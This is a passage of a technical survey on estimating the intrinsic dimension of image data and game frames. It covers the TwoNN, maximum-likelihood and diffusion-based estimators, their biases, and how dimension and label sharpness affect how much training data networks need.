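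Facco and colleagues instead estimate $d$ by fitting a line. If $F$ is the share of ratios up to $\mu$, the formula above gives $-\log(1-F) = d\log\mu$, so they plot $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\mu$ and take the slope of the best line through the origin. They leave out the largest 10 per cent of ratios because a few isolated points can tilt the line. Dropping the largest of the five ratios above gives a slope of 6.8. This differs from the earlier estimate of 5.9 because the sample is tiny; the two methods agree on large samples.

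Leaving out the largest ratios can change the estimate a great deal. In a test with 2,500 points per set, TwoNN estimated 14.1 dimensions for a 14-dimensional cube and 6.1 for a 20-dimensional set with many distant outliers. After Facco and colleagues removed the largest ratios, the estimates were 13.9 and 22.2. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* ranks TwoNN among the best methods that treat the surface as locally flat.

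### Why estimates fall short in high dimension

Scatter 50,000 points evenly in a 40-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Each point has on average a 50,000th of the volume to itself, which is a small cube with a side of

$$50{,}000^{-1/40} \approx 0.76.$$

The typical spacing between neighbours is therefore about three quarters of the cube's width along every axis. The straight-line distance is longer. A ball must have a radius of at least 1.24 to contain one other point on average, while two points picked at random are about 2.6 apart. Such neighbours are too far apart to be local in any useful sense, and reducing the spacing to 0.1 would take $10^{40}$ points.

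The estimates come out too low because these large balls stick out of the cube. Widening a ball then adds fewer points than expected, as happens in a lower dimension. Points are also more likely to lie near the boundary in higher dimensions. In a square, 19 per cent of points lie within 0.05 of an edge, but in the 40-dimensional cube 98.5 per cent lie that close to a face.

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* measured how far estimates fall below the true dimension, using 32,000 points in cubes of known dimension. Estimates based on each point's two nearest neighbours were 1.97 for a true dimension of 2, but only 34 for a true dimension of 50. Using the 16th and 32nd neighbours instead lowered the estimate for 50 dimensions to 30.

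Schulte and Rügamer ran a similar test with 5,000 points in a ball, repeated 20 times for each true dimension. Both TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator underestimated the dimension by more as it rose, and other choices of $k$ did not fix this. Changing the ambient dimension while keeping the true dimension at 50 made little difference, so a large number of pixels is not the problem in itself.

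Some methods try to correct the bias by calibration. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) averages $-\log\log(R_k/R_j)$, where $R_k$ and $R_j$ are the distances to two chosen neighbours, and converts the average into a dimension with constants tuned to the sample size. An older method, DANCo, compares the data with an artificial sample of the same size drawn from a ball. Calibration helps only if the data resemble the reference sample. Facco and colleagues found that DANCo estimated a dimension of about 13 for the 20-dimensional set with outliers.

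### Choosing the number of neighbours

A larger $k$ averages out more of the randomness, but the neighbourhoods then reach further past the edges of the data and are more distorted by curvature, while a smaller $k$ makes the estimate more sensitive to noise. Adding data can make the estimate worse, because the nearest neighbours may become so close that noise dominates the distances between them.

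Facco and colleagues demonstrated this with 50,000 points on a flat sheet, with slight noise added in 20 directions. They ran TwoNN on random subsets of different sizes. With about 1,000 points, the estimate levelled off at 2, the sheet's true dimension. With more points it rose, and with very few it fell towards 1, because two points always lie on a line. They take the value where the estimate levels off as the dimension that matters.

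Shrinking the data set wastes most of it. *An unsupervised tour* uses a method called Gride, which keeps all the points and compares more distant neighbours, such as the fourth and eighth. On a noisy spiral of 20,000 points, Gride favoured the correct dimension of one when neighbours were about three times as far apart as the noise was wide, whereas TwoNN still favoured two at four times. Gride's error bars can mislead because they reflect only random error, which shrinks as more distant neighbours are used, while the error from the edges of the data grows. For a two-dimensional set, ratios based on the 256th neighbour gave $1.930 \pm 0.001$.

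### Traps in recorded gameplay

These methods treat images as independent draws, but consecutive frames of a game lie along a path. Consecutive inputs to the agent are even more alike, since each stack of four frames shares three with the next. If a frame's nearest neighbours are the frames just before and after it, the method estimates the dimension of the path rather than the game's. For evenly spaced frames on a straight path, the maximum-likelihood estimator with $k = 20$ gives 1.2, however many variables the game has.

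TwoNN can also overestimate the dimension. When the motion in a video is steady, the previous and next frames are equally far from the current one, so the ratio of the two distances is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the estimate is infinite. A random subset of the frames has irregular gaps, which brings the estimate back towards 1, but that is also wrong.

One remedy is to keep only frames that are far apart in time. Facco and colleagues did this with a simulated molecule, keeping one configuration every six nanoseconds for a total of 9,512. For a game, keeping one frame every ten seconds gives 180 frames from a half-hour episode, so collecting 50,000 frames takes about 140 hours of play. Another option, which requires less play, is to keep more frames but ignore those from the same episode when finding a frame's nearest neighbours. Either way, the estimate should stay the same when the gap between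 frames doubles.

Exact repeats cause a different failure. A deterministic game always opens with the same screen, and an agent that repeats its actions reproduces the whole episode. The distance $T_1$ is then zero, its logarithm is infinite and the estimate is zero. Ignoring neighbours from the same episode does not help, because the copies are in other episodes. Deleting duplicates helps, but it leaves frames that differ only in one digit of a timer, which also lower the estimate. Randomly repeating actions makes episodes diverge, though they still share their first frames.

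Even without duplicate images, equal distances cause problems because old games place objects on whole pixels. Across all 6,561 positions of the white four-pixel square, every image has at least two nearest neighbours at a distance of exactly 2.83, so TwoNN divides by zero. Away from the border, the maximum-likelihood estimator with $k = 20$ gives a dimension of 6.35, although the square's position has only two coordinates. Sharp edges cause part of this excess, and ties among the outer neighbours cause the rest. Blurring the images reduces the effect of the edges, and comparing more distant neighbours reduces the effect of the ties.

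Small objects can inflate the estimate in a way that is hard to notice. Moving the ball in Breakout changes at most 16 pixels, so at full contrast it adds at most 16 to the squared distance between two frames. If something larger also moves, the nearest neighbours are the frames that match the larger object, and the ball can be anywhere in them. Suppose the two nearest frames are at distances of 4 and 5 without the ball, which gives a local estimate of 4.5. If the ball adds 16 to both squared distances, the distances become 5.66 and 6.40 and the estimate rises to 8.1. The ball has only two coordinates, but it acts like noise and raises the estimate by 3.6. One can check for this by erasing the ball from every frame and estimating again.

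Another option is to measure distance in a learned representation instead of in pixels. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) filmed or simulated nine physical systems, including pendulums and flames. They trained a network to predict the next two frames from the current two, then ran the Levina–Bickel estimator on the network's compressed representation of the frames. This gave the correct dimension for every system whose dimension they knew, such as 4 for a rigid double pendulum and 6 for an elastic one. Estimates from the raw images were less accurate.

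Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, reasoning that positions and velocities come in pairs. This rounding hides errors of up to 1. Their training also minimised squared pixel error. In a game, a network trained this way could leave out a tiny ball while adding little to the error, so the learned distance might fail on the same objects as the original one.

### Rising curves inside neural networks

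Researchers often run these estimators on the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer. Most studies find that the estimate rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones, and many researchers interpret the rise as the network forming abstractions. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true dimension cannot rise, because ordinary layers obey the same limit on stretching as a smooth rendering map. Their proof covers convolutions, the usual activation functions, pooling, normalisation and, when the inputs are bounded, the attention layers of language models. It does not cover operations that round or switch abruptly.

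Schulte and Rügamer compared this with the published curves for image classifiers, which use 500 photographs from each of seven categories. Estimates for single categories also rise, so mixing categories does not explain the pattern. They found the same rise in three language models, Llama, Mistral and Pythia, on 10,000 passages of text. Researchers commonly call such estimates lower bounds and compare only the shapes of the curves. Schulte and Rügamer argue that if the estimate rises where the true value cannot, the bias differs between layers, so the shape is not reliable either.

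They then looked for what the estimators do track. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, so their ratios shrink towards 1 and the estimate rises. Layer width cannot explain this, because it is constant in the language models, and the average angle between representations hardly changes. The representations grow longer from layer to layer, but this alone does not explain the rise, because multiplying every distance by the same factor leaves the ratios unchanged.

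The closest match was the entropy of the variance. Let $p_i$ be the share of the total variance that lies along the $i$-th principal direction. The entropy is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

which equals $\log m$ if the variance is spread equally over $m$ directions. It rises and falls across the layers much as the dimension estimates do, in language models and image models alike. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly variance is spread over straight directions. This is a correlation, and they leave the theory behind it to future work.

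The proof applies to the limit of vanishing distances, but a layer can change how many dimensions the data appear to have at larger distances. For example, a strip 1 unit long and 0.001 wide looks one-dimensional at a distance of 0.1. If a layer stretches its width a thousandfold, the strip looks two-dimensional at that distance, although its true dimension was always 2. A rising curve may therefore correctly show that small variations have become large enough to measure. That would be useful to know about a network that has to find a small ball, but the number of degrees of freedom would not have increased.

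Comparisons between data sets are more reliable, since no theorem rules out the order of the estimates. On uniform samples of equal size, a higher true dimension usually gives a higher estimate. A large gap between two games is therefore informative if the number of frames, the resolution and the estimator are the same. Ratios between estimates are not reliable, because true dimensions of 50 and 2 were estimated as 34 and 1.97. Even the order can be wrong if the data have different shapes, as when the 20-dimensional set with outliers got a lower estimate than the 14-dimensional cube.

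### Reading the dimension from a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. To do this, it learns the score, the direction of change that increases a noisy image's probability fastest. Near a low-dimensional surface, the score points back towards the surface.

The method in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* adds a little noise to one image many times and collects the diffusion model's score vectors for the noisy copies. These vectors should span all the directions that lead off the surface, so subtracting the number of these directions from $D$ gives $d$. The method needs more score vectors than the image has values, so it is very slow for large images.

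Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, found a faster way, called FLIPD. Suppose noise of size $\sigma$ blurs data on a $d$-dimensional surface. The share of data close enough to contribute at a point on the surface grows as $\sigma^d$, while the noise spreads each contribution over a volume of $\sigma^D$. The density there is therefore proportional to $\sigma^{d-D}$, and plotting its logarithm against $\log\sigma$ gives a slope of $d - D$. An earlier method, LIDL, trained a separate model for each noise level to measure this slope. FLIPD computes it from the score $s$ of a single model. If the model adds noise without rescaling the image,

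$$\text{FLIPD}(x) = D + \sigma^2\left(\operatorname{tr}\nabla s(x) + \lVert s(x)\rVert^2\right).$$

The trace term adds up how fast the score changes along each axis. If the data lie on a wide flat sheet, the score is nearly zero at the sheet and changes by $-1/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance in each of the $D - d$ directions perpendicular to it. The bracket is therefore $-(D-d)/\sigma^2$, and the formula gives $d$.

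FLIPD's average error was 1.3 on an artificial mixture of 10-, 30- and 90-dimensional sets in a 100-dimensional space, while the errors of the other four methods tested ranged from 8 to 62. It did worse on a mixture of 10-, 80- and 200-dimensional sets in an 800-dimensional space, where its error was 14 and a simple local version of PCA was almost exact. FLIPD still ranked the components correctly in every mixture. It took 0.2 seconds for a high-resolution photograph, while just collecting the score vectors for the older method took two and a half hours.

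Results on real pictures are harder to trust. Kamkari and colleagues estimated average dimensions of about 130 for handwritten digits and 170 for small pictures of clothing, using a plain fully connected network. With a U-Net, a network design that generates better images, their automatic rule for choosing the noise level stopped giving sensible values. They acknowledge that the estimates depend strongly on the network. The rankings of images by estimated dimension were more reliable, with correlations above 0.8 with compressed file size on four data sets, though file size measures information content rather than dimension.

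*Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites diffusion-based estimates of 66 for the handwritten digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and describes an earlier set of maximum-likelihood estimates as severely low. Nearest-neighbour methods give between 8 and 13 for the digit 1. The bias measured on cubes, where the estimate was 34 for a true dimension of 50, seems too small to explain the gap between 13 and 66. The two kinds of method probably also measure at different scales, with the diffusion models picking up fine variations in the pen strokes or the scans.

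The 2024 proof covered only flat surfaces. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025) extended it to smooth curved surfaces, and to collections of them separated by gaps, in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*. The result still requires a perfectly learned score and noise that shrinks to zero. *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (2026) notes that at any fixed noise level the estimate has an error that depends on that level, and that an imperfect score adds further errors.

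Noise already present in the data makes this worse. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) derives a lower bound on the average estimate for data with thickness $\tau$, meaning that they scatter by about $\tau$ around the surface:

$$\frac{D\tau^2 + d\sigma^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

For an 84 by 84 frame with four degrees of freedom and a thickness of 0.01, the bound is 3,530 when $\sigma = 0.01$, 74 when $\sigma = 0.1$, and 4.7 when $\sigma = 1$.

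Other diffusion-based methods also depend on the noise level. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) counts the independent directions in which a model's denoised image changes when its noisy input changes. It uses the noise level that gives the lowest count, which favours low estimates. Kiani and colleagues used a smoothed count because training the models and estimating from them can be unstable.

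Clean game frames have no thickness, but their sharp edges and finite number can also distort the estimate. For the four-pixel square, the 6,561 images and their distances are known, so one can calculate what FLIPD would give with a perfect score. Away from the border, the estimate is about 0.6 at $\sigma = 1$ and about 11 at $\sigma = 1.5$. At the lower level, the noise is too small to connect neighbouring positions, while at the higher level it mixes in thousands of positions that are all equally far away. The estimate passes through the correct value of 2 as the noise increases but does not level off there, so one could not identify that value without already knowing it.

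## Measured dimensions of images and their effect on learning

Estimates of intrinsic dimension for well-known image collections range from about 7 for handwritten digits to 43 for varied photographs, far below the number of pixel values in each image. These estimates become unreliable above about 30. In experiments that vary intrinsic dimension and image size separately, neural networks need more training examples as the intrinsic dimension rises, but hardly any more as the images get larger. Other properties of the images can matter just as much. Most of this evidence comes from photographs and videos of physical systems, because published estimates for raw game frames are scarce.

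### Seven collections of images

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied the maximum-likelihood estimator, with MacKay and Ghahramani's correction, to seven datasets used to train and compare image-recognition systems. They tried several values of $k$, the number of neighbours.

| Collection | Content | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | $k=20$ |
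|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN | house numbers | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 categories | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CelebA | faces | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 categories | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | everyday scenes | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 categories | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

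An ImageNet picture is stored as 150,528 numbers, so even the highest estimate is about 3,500 times smaller than the ambient dimension.

Most of the estimates roughly double between $k=3$ and $k=20$ in a suspiciously regular pattern, although the corrected average should be about right for every $k$ if the estimator's assumptions hold. The published formula divides a sum of $k-1$ logarithms by $k-1$, but the printed figures are consistent with dividing by $k-2$. That would shrink each estimate by a factor of $(k-2)/(k-1)$, which is one half at $k=3$ and 0.95 at $k=20$. Reversing this puts the MNIST estimates between 13 and 15 at every $k$ and the ImageNet estimates between 45 and 52, but the CelebA estimates still rise from 18 to 27. If this reading is right, most of the increase with $k$ comes from the calculation rather than the images, and the $k=20$ figures are the ones to use.

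Pope and colleagues write that the ranking of the collections by dimension does not depend on $k$. This is nearly true, but CelebA ranks below CIFAR-100 at $k=3$ and above it at $k=20$. They also suggest that classifiers are less accurate on collections of higher dimension. The best accuracies at the time on MNIST (99.8 per cent) and ImageNet (88.6 per cent) fit this pattern, but those on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 do not. The dimension estimates are higher for CIFAR-10, yet the best accuracy was 99.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 93.5 per cent on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 has 10 categories and CIFAR-100 has 100, and choosing among fewer categories is easier whatever the dimension of the images.

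Other estimators give very different figures. A method based on path lengths between neighbours gave 7 for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Maximum likelihood with $k=5$ gave 11 for MNIST and 21 for CIFAR-10, TwoNN gave 15 and 11, and GeoMLE, which is designed to correct for curvature and uneven density, gave 25 and 96. The ranking of the datasets also changes, since TwoNN puts MNIST above both sets of small photographs. TwoNN is close to maximum likelihood with $k=2$, so its low figure for CIFAR-10 may come from near-duplicate pictures or from details of the software.

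### A test on generated pictures

Nobody knows the true dimension of a collection of photographs, so Pope and colleagues made pictures whose dimension had a known upper limit. They used BigGAN, a network that turns 128 random numbers into a 128-by-128-pixel colour picture, to generate pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog. For each set of pictures, they left a chosen number of inputs free and set the rest to zero. The generator stretches distances by at most a constant factor, so its pictures cannot have more dimensions than it has free inputs. They obtained these estimates from 10,000 pictures in each set.

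| Free inputs | $k=3$ | $k=10$ | $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 18.2 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 27.1 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 32.1 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 31.7 | 31.3 |

These figures depend on $k$ in the same way. With 8 free inputs, undoing the suspected factor gives between 12.2 and 12.5 for all eleven values of $k$ in the full results.

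For 4 to 16 inputs, the estimates at larger $k$ are above the upper limit. Sharp outlines are one possible cause, because moving an outline can double the measured dimension. For 64 and 128 inputs, the estimates are too similar to tell the two sets apart. They are also far too low if the generator uses all its inputs, but it may not. With 10 free inputs, the estimates for pictures of coffee stayed below 10, and Pope and colleagues concluded that those pictures probably had fewer than 10 dimensions.

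An estimate in the thirties could therefore come from a set with 40 dimensions or one with more than 100. ImageNet has 1.2 million pictures instead of 10,000, but this helps little, because in a 64-dimensional set, 120 times as many points brings neighbours only about 7 per cent closer together. The figure of 43 is good evidence that ImageNet has far fewer than 150,528 dimensions, though the true number may not be close to 43.

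*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) treats TwoNN estimates as lower bounds for this reason. It finds that the set of all images a network would accept as a concept has a far higher dimension than natural pictures of that concept. This conclusion holds if the higher estimate is the one that is too low. However, the generated dog images show that dimension estimates are not always lower bounds, at least for maximum likelihood.

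### Varying the two dimensions separately

Pope and colleagues also used the generator to test how dimension affects learning. They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, to tell basenjis from beagles in generated pictures with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs. Every picture had 32 by 32 colour pixels, or 3,072 numbers. They trained the network on sets of up to about 10,000 pictures until it fitted each set completely, then measured its accuracy on 1,700 new ones. With more free inputs, the network needed more training pictures to reach the same accuracy.

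They then kept all 128 inputs free and changed the size of the pictures. The published curves cover widths from 16 to 128 pixels, so the ambient dimension varies 64-fold, from 768 to 49,152 numbers per picture. The curves were nearly the same, so the number of training pictures needed hardly depended on picture size.

Together, these two experiments are the best evidence that intrinsic rather than ambient dimension matters, because each changes one while holding the other fixed. The resizing result agrees with Xu and colleagues' CartPole test, which did not vary intrinsic dimension.

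The experiment does not show what happens when extra pixels carry unrelated detail, because resizing copies or drops pixels and the extra numbers are almost entirely redundant. Freeing more inputs also makes the dogs more varied in every way, which may bring some basenjis closer to beagles. The networks may then need more examples partly because the breeds are harder to separate, not only because there are more directions to cover.

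### Real pictures, noise and letters

Pope and colleagues repeated the learning test on real images, using five random pairs of categories from each of four collections. They resized all images to 32 by 32 pixels. At $k=5$, the average estimates of intrinsic dimension were 11 for MNIST, 13 for SVHN, 18 for CIFAR-10 and 22 for ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is well below the 38 in the table because these sets each contain only two categories, at a much lower resolution.

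Datasets with higher estimated dimension generally needed more training images. But some of the accuracy curves crossed when there were few examples, and the results for SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer than their estimates suggest. Dimension alone therefore does not determine difficulty, or the order would be the same at every sample size. The crossings are consistent with theory, in which dimension determines how fast the error falls as data are added and other properties determine its starting level.

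In another test they added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures in 256 to 2,560 directions. The estimated dimension at $k=5$ rose from 28 to 197, far below the number of noise directions, and accuracy generally fell as the estimate rose. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with the dogs, because noise in 2,560 directions disturbs most of a picture that has only 3,072 numbers, so it hides the object as well as adding dimensions.

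The last test used letters in different typefaces, with up to four kinds of transformation: scaling, shifting, rotating and shearing. Of the tests, this one is most like a game, where a program draws the same few shapes in different places. With 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 kinds of transformation, the estimated dimensions at $k=5$ were 3.2, 5.9, 7.8, 8.8 and 9.4. The true dimension of the untransformed set is zero, because it is a finite list of shapes. The network generally needed more examples when there were more kinds of transformation, though shifting and rotating a letter can also make it look more like a different letter.

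### How tangled the classes are

Each of these tests may have changed the boundary between the classes along with the dimension. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *The Effect of Manifold Entanglement and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Learning*, tried to separate the effects of the two. They define the entanglement of two classes as the number of connected flat pieces needed to divide them perfectly. One piece is enough to divide two separate clumps of points, but two spirals wound around each other need many.

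Counting the pieces for real pictures would require a perfect classifier, so they used a simpler measure, the accuracy of the best single cut. By this measure, MNIST was the easiest to divide, followed by a set of clothing pictures, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Their estimated dimensions follow the same order. The ordering that Pope and colleagues found on real pictures could therefore come from either the dimension of the pictures or how easily they can be divided.

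Kienitz and colleagues then built artificial data in which they could set each property separately. They started with two spirals in a plane and varied how far the spirals wound. They added up to ten coordinates of random numbers to raise the intrinsic dimension, or up to ten coordinates of zeros to raise only the ambient dimension. They rotated the result at random so that the network could not directly pick out the useful coordinates. Then they counted how many training points the network needed to reach a set accuracy.

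In a regression over 605 combinations, each extra unit of winding added about 168 to the number of training points needed, and each extra intrinsic dimension added about 10. The winding varied by only one unit and the intrinsic dimension by ten, so over their full ranges they added about 168 and 100 points. In a second data set, with a staircase as the boundary, the corresponding totals were about 109 and 62. Entanglement had the larger effect in both data sets, but by a factor of less than two over these ranges. The ambient dimension made no significant difference for the spirals. For the staircase, a higher ambient dimension slightly reduced the number of points needed, which Kienitz and colleagues could not explain.

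The effect of intrinsic dimension depended on how tangled the spirals were. An extra dimension required almost no additional training points for the least tangled spirals, but about 33 for the most tangled. A straight boundary depends on only one direction, no matter how many others the data vary in, while a winding boundary gives the network more ways to rely on a random coordinate as if it were useful.

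They found a similar pattern on real pictures, using SVHN's eights and nines and CIFAR-10's cats and dogs. They reduced the entanglement by replacing the examples nearest the boundary with slightly altered copies of easier ones, and raised the dimension by adding up to 150 dimensions of noise. On the original sets, the full amount of noise raised the number of examples needed by about 4 or 5 per cent of the available data. Once they had replaced enough of the difficult examples, the noise had no significant effect. Each regression used only 27 combinations, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

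In all these experiments, the added dimensions were unrelated to the labels. The theoretical growth with $d$ applies to the worst case, where the answer can vary along every direction, so the modest, roughly linear increases do not contradict it.

### Why medical images are harder

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, trained six convolutional networks on seven sets of medical scans, such as brain MRIs and chest X-rays, and on four of the image collections that Pope and colleagues had used. Each task had two classes and between 500 and 1,750 training images. Within each of these two groups, the error on new images generally rose with estimated dimension. But at about the same dimension and with the same number of training images, the networks did much worse on the medical scans than on the other collections.

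To explain the gap, they measured what they call label sharpness:

$$K_F = \max_{j,k} \frac{|y_j - y_k|}{\lVert x_j - x_k\rVert}.$$

The labels $y$ are 0 or 1, so $K_F$ is one divided by the smallest distance between two images with different labels. It was typically about $2.5\times10^{-4}$ for the medical sets and $1\times10^{-4}$ for the others, so the closest pair with different labels is about two and a half times closer in a medical set. This makes sense because a small tumour changes the label of a breast scan but leaves most of the image unchanged. Similarly, a Pong frame in which the paddle just misses the ball differs only slightly from one in which it hits.

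If the network fits its training data perfectly, a bound on its error on new images grows as

$$L \propto K_F\, N^{-1/d},$$

where $N$ is the number of training images. Taking the bound as an estimate shows how curves can cross. Suppose one set has 10 dimensions and another has 20, but labels are 2.5 times sharper in the first. The first set has the higher error until $N$ reaches $2.5^{20}$, or about 91 million images. At ordinary sample sizes, label sharpness would matter more than a twofold difference in dimension.

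Sharpness probably does not explain the whole gap. In this formula it multiplies the error by the same factor at every dimension, so on a logarithmic plot it should raise the medical curve without making it steeper. Konz and Mazurowski report that including $K_F$ made their formula fit the data better, but they acknowledge that other differences between the two kinds of image could be responsible. They also found that networks trained on sets with sharper labels tended to lose more accuracy under adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image to fool the network. This suggests that $K_F$ measures a real property of the datasets.

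*Pre-processing and Compression* (Konz and Mazurowski, 2024) also measured how the estimated dimension changes as images pass through the same networks. It rose and then fell through the layers, as usual, peaking at roughly twice the estimate for the images themselves. Across the eleven sets of images, the peak correlated with the estimate for the images at 0.89. The peak came on average 57 per cent of the way through the network for ordinary images and 35 per cent for medical ones. Konz and Mazurowski suggest that this is because diagnosis depends on less abstract features. Schulte and Rügamer's proof implies that the doubling cannot be a real gain in degrees of freedom. The correlation is easier to accept, since images that vary in more ways should still do so after a few layers.

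### Films of physical systems

The true dimension of photographs is unknown, but that of a pendulum follows from the laws of motion. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied nine physical systems in *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*. Their network, which predicts video frames, compresses each pair of frames from 98,304 numbers to 64. Huang (2023), in *Discovering Low-Dimensional State Variables from High-Dimensional Observation Data*, lists maximum-likelihood estimates of the dimension from the raw frames and from those 64 numbers.

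| System | Raw frames | Network's 64 numbers | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular motion | 3.67 | 2.19 | 2 |
| Reaction–diffusion | 2.20 | 2.16 | 2 |
| Single pendulum | 3.65 | 2.05 | 2 |
| Rigid double pendulum | 7.08 | 4.71 | 4 |
| Swing stick | 11.47 | 4.89 | 4 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 7.55 | 5.34 | 6 |
| Air dancer | 8.09 | 7.57 | unknown |
| Lava lamp | 7.99 | 7.89 | unknown |
| Fire | 20.10 | 24.70 | unknown |

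The errors in the raw estimates look much like the effect of sharp edges. For the circular motion, the single pendulum and the rigid double pendulum, the raw estimate is about 1.8 times the true count, close to the doubling that a moving edge can cause. The reaction–diffusion system is a spiral wave without sharp edges, and its raw estimate is only 1.1 times the true count. The raw estimate for the swing stick, a pair of linked rods, is nearly three times the true count. Its video is a real recording, so camera noise and changes in the light may add to the effect of the edges.

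The network's compressed numbers give much better estimates, but not exact ones. The correct counts that Chen and colleagues reported depend partly on rounding to even numbers. Rounding to the nearest whole number would wrongly give 5 for the rigid double pendulum, the swing stick and the elastic double pendulum. The reaction–diffusion result is also weaker than it looks because, according to the paper's appendix, all its frames come from one simulation, which traces a single path through the possible states.

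The appendix compares five estimators on the same compressed numbers. For the single pendulum, all five gave almost exactly 2. For the elastic double pendulum, they gave between 4.0 and 5.3, all below the true count of 6. For the circular motion, they ranged from 2.2 to 6.3. The choice of estimator therefore still matters even with a good representation. Maximum likelihood was judged the best choice here partly because its estimates could be checked against the true answers.

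In *Physics-informed Discovery of State Variables in Second-Order and Hamiltonian Systems*, Chavelli, Khoo and colleagues object that rounding the estimated dimension to an even number invites confirmation bias. Instead of using an estimator, they give a second network ten internal variables, with a penalty that turns off any it does not need, and count those that remain active. The counts were correct for all five systems they tried. But their design pairs each position with its rate of change, so it also assumes an even number. They set the strength of the penalty separately for each system, and allowed the most freedom for the elastic pendulum, which has the most variables. These settings may partly explain the correct counts.

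Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, used a network that also penalises internal variables that change abruptly over time. They report estimates that tend to be closer to the true counts, probably because the penalty makes the internal representation smoother. They also switched the estimator from maximum likelihood to DANCo, which may explain part of the improvement.

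The number of variables does not determine what they are. A pendulum's state can be described by its angle and angular velocity, or by many other pairs of quantities computed from them. In *Learning state variables for physical systems*, a commentary on the 2022 paper, Kramer points out that the variables the network finds have no units and need not correspond to quantities such as velocity or pressure. An expert still has to interpret them.

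A low-dimensional description can nevertheless improve prediction. A network that predicts a long film feeds its own output back in, so errors accumulate until the picture blurs or breaks up. With 64 internal numbers, predictions can drift towards combinations that no real frame produces. A second network removes most of the extra dimensions by compressing the 64 numbers into a smaller code, with one number per state variable. For the double pendulum, Huang reports that predictions through four variables stayed stable for longer, and that a hybrid method, which predicts several steps with the 64 numbers and then one with the four, was both stable and more accurate. The appendix also gives a proof that predictions through the smaller code stay close to real frames, but it assumes that predicted frames always have codes that real frames produce, which is most of what it is meant to show.

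### Several dimensions in one collection

In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2023), Brown and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension differs between categories of images in the same collection. A single estimate for the whole collection hides these differences. Konz and Mazurowski knew of this work but used one dimension for each dataset to make their formula easier to interpret. The images that Pope and colleagues generated also suggest that categories differ, since the estimates were lower for coffee than for basenjis even though both were generated with ten free inputs.

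The estimate of 43 for ImageNet combines 1,000 categories and gives more weight to the low-dimensional ones, because the estimator averages the inverses of the dimensions. If half the pictures had 20 dimensions and half had 80, a perfect estimator would give 32.

Local estimates of dimension can also vary between frames of a single game. In the coin-collecting game of Curry and colleagues, they ranged from 6 to 21. For four of the eight frames they plotted, the slope of the neighbour count fell and then rose again as the radius grew. Noise alone does not explain the rise, because it would make the slope fall as the radius grows. Curry and colleagues interpret the rise as a low-dimensional piece sticking out of a higher-dimensional body. Separate clusters of frames could also make the slope rise, as the brick patterns do in Breakout.

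An episode lasted only 18 steps on average, and the slopes used between 50 and 90 neighbours, so most of these neighbours must come from different episodes. The estimates are therefore unlikely to reflect only the path of one episode.

Curry and colleagues also tracked the local dimension over time in two episodes. It rose around the time the agent collected a coin, and again when new spotlights entered the room. In one episode it fell when two spotlights merged, which is consistent with the dimension reflecting the number of moving objects. They suggest that it also rises when the agent is choosing between fleeing a spotlight and going for a coin. The dimension would then depend on the agent's decision as well as the scene, but two episodes are too few to tell whether it does.

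### Estimates for game frames

The coin-game figures come from a trained network, so they do not show how many dimensions the raw frames have. Direct estimates for raw game frames seem to be rare, and the table for photographs has no well-known counterpart for games. Tiwari and colleagues (2023) use frames from the Atari game Seaquest to illustrate a surface along which an agent moves, but their published estimates are for the sensor readings of simulated robots.

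The filmed and simulated pendulums are the nearest substitute for a measurement of Pong. Like a simple game, each shows a few rigid objects moving in front of a plain background, and each observation contains more than one frame. Excluding the swing stick, their raw estimates were 1.3 to 1.8 times the true number of variables. Pong has about six variables in a frame stack, so the same ratios would give an estimate of roughly 8 to 11. Small objects, repeated frames and whole-pixel movement could push a real measurement outside that range. An estimate near 10 would still be consistent with Pong having only six variables.

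## When the picture and the task differ in dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a game's images counts every way the picture can vary, while the task-relevant dimension counts only the state variables that matter for reward and for choosing actions. The two can differ widely, and a game can be hard to learn even when both are small. An agent can provably learn a small hidden state from images if it has a limited set of ways to map images to states and can reach every state. In practice, visual distractions have cut agents' scores by two thirds without changing the task, and people took eleven times as long to finish a game when its textures changed but its rules did not.

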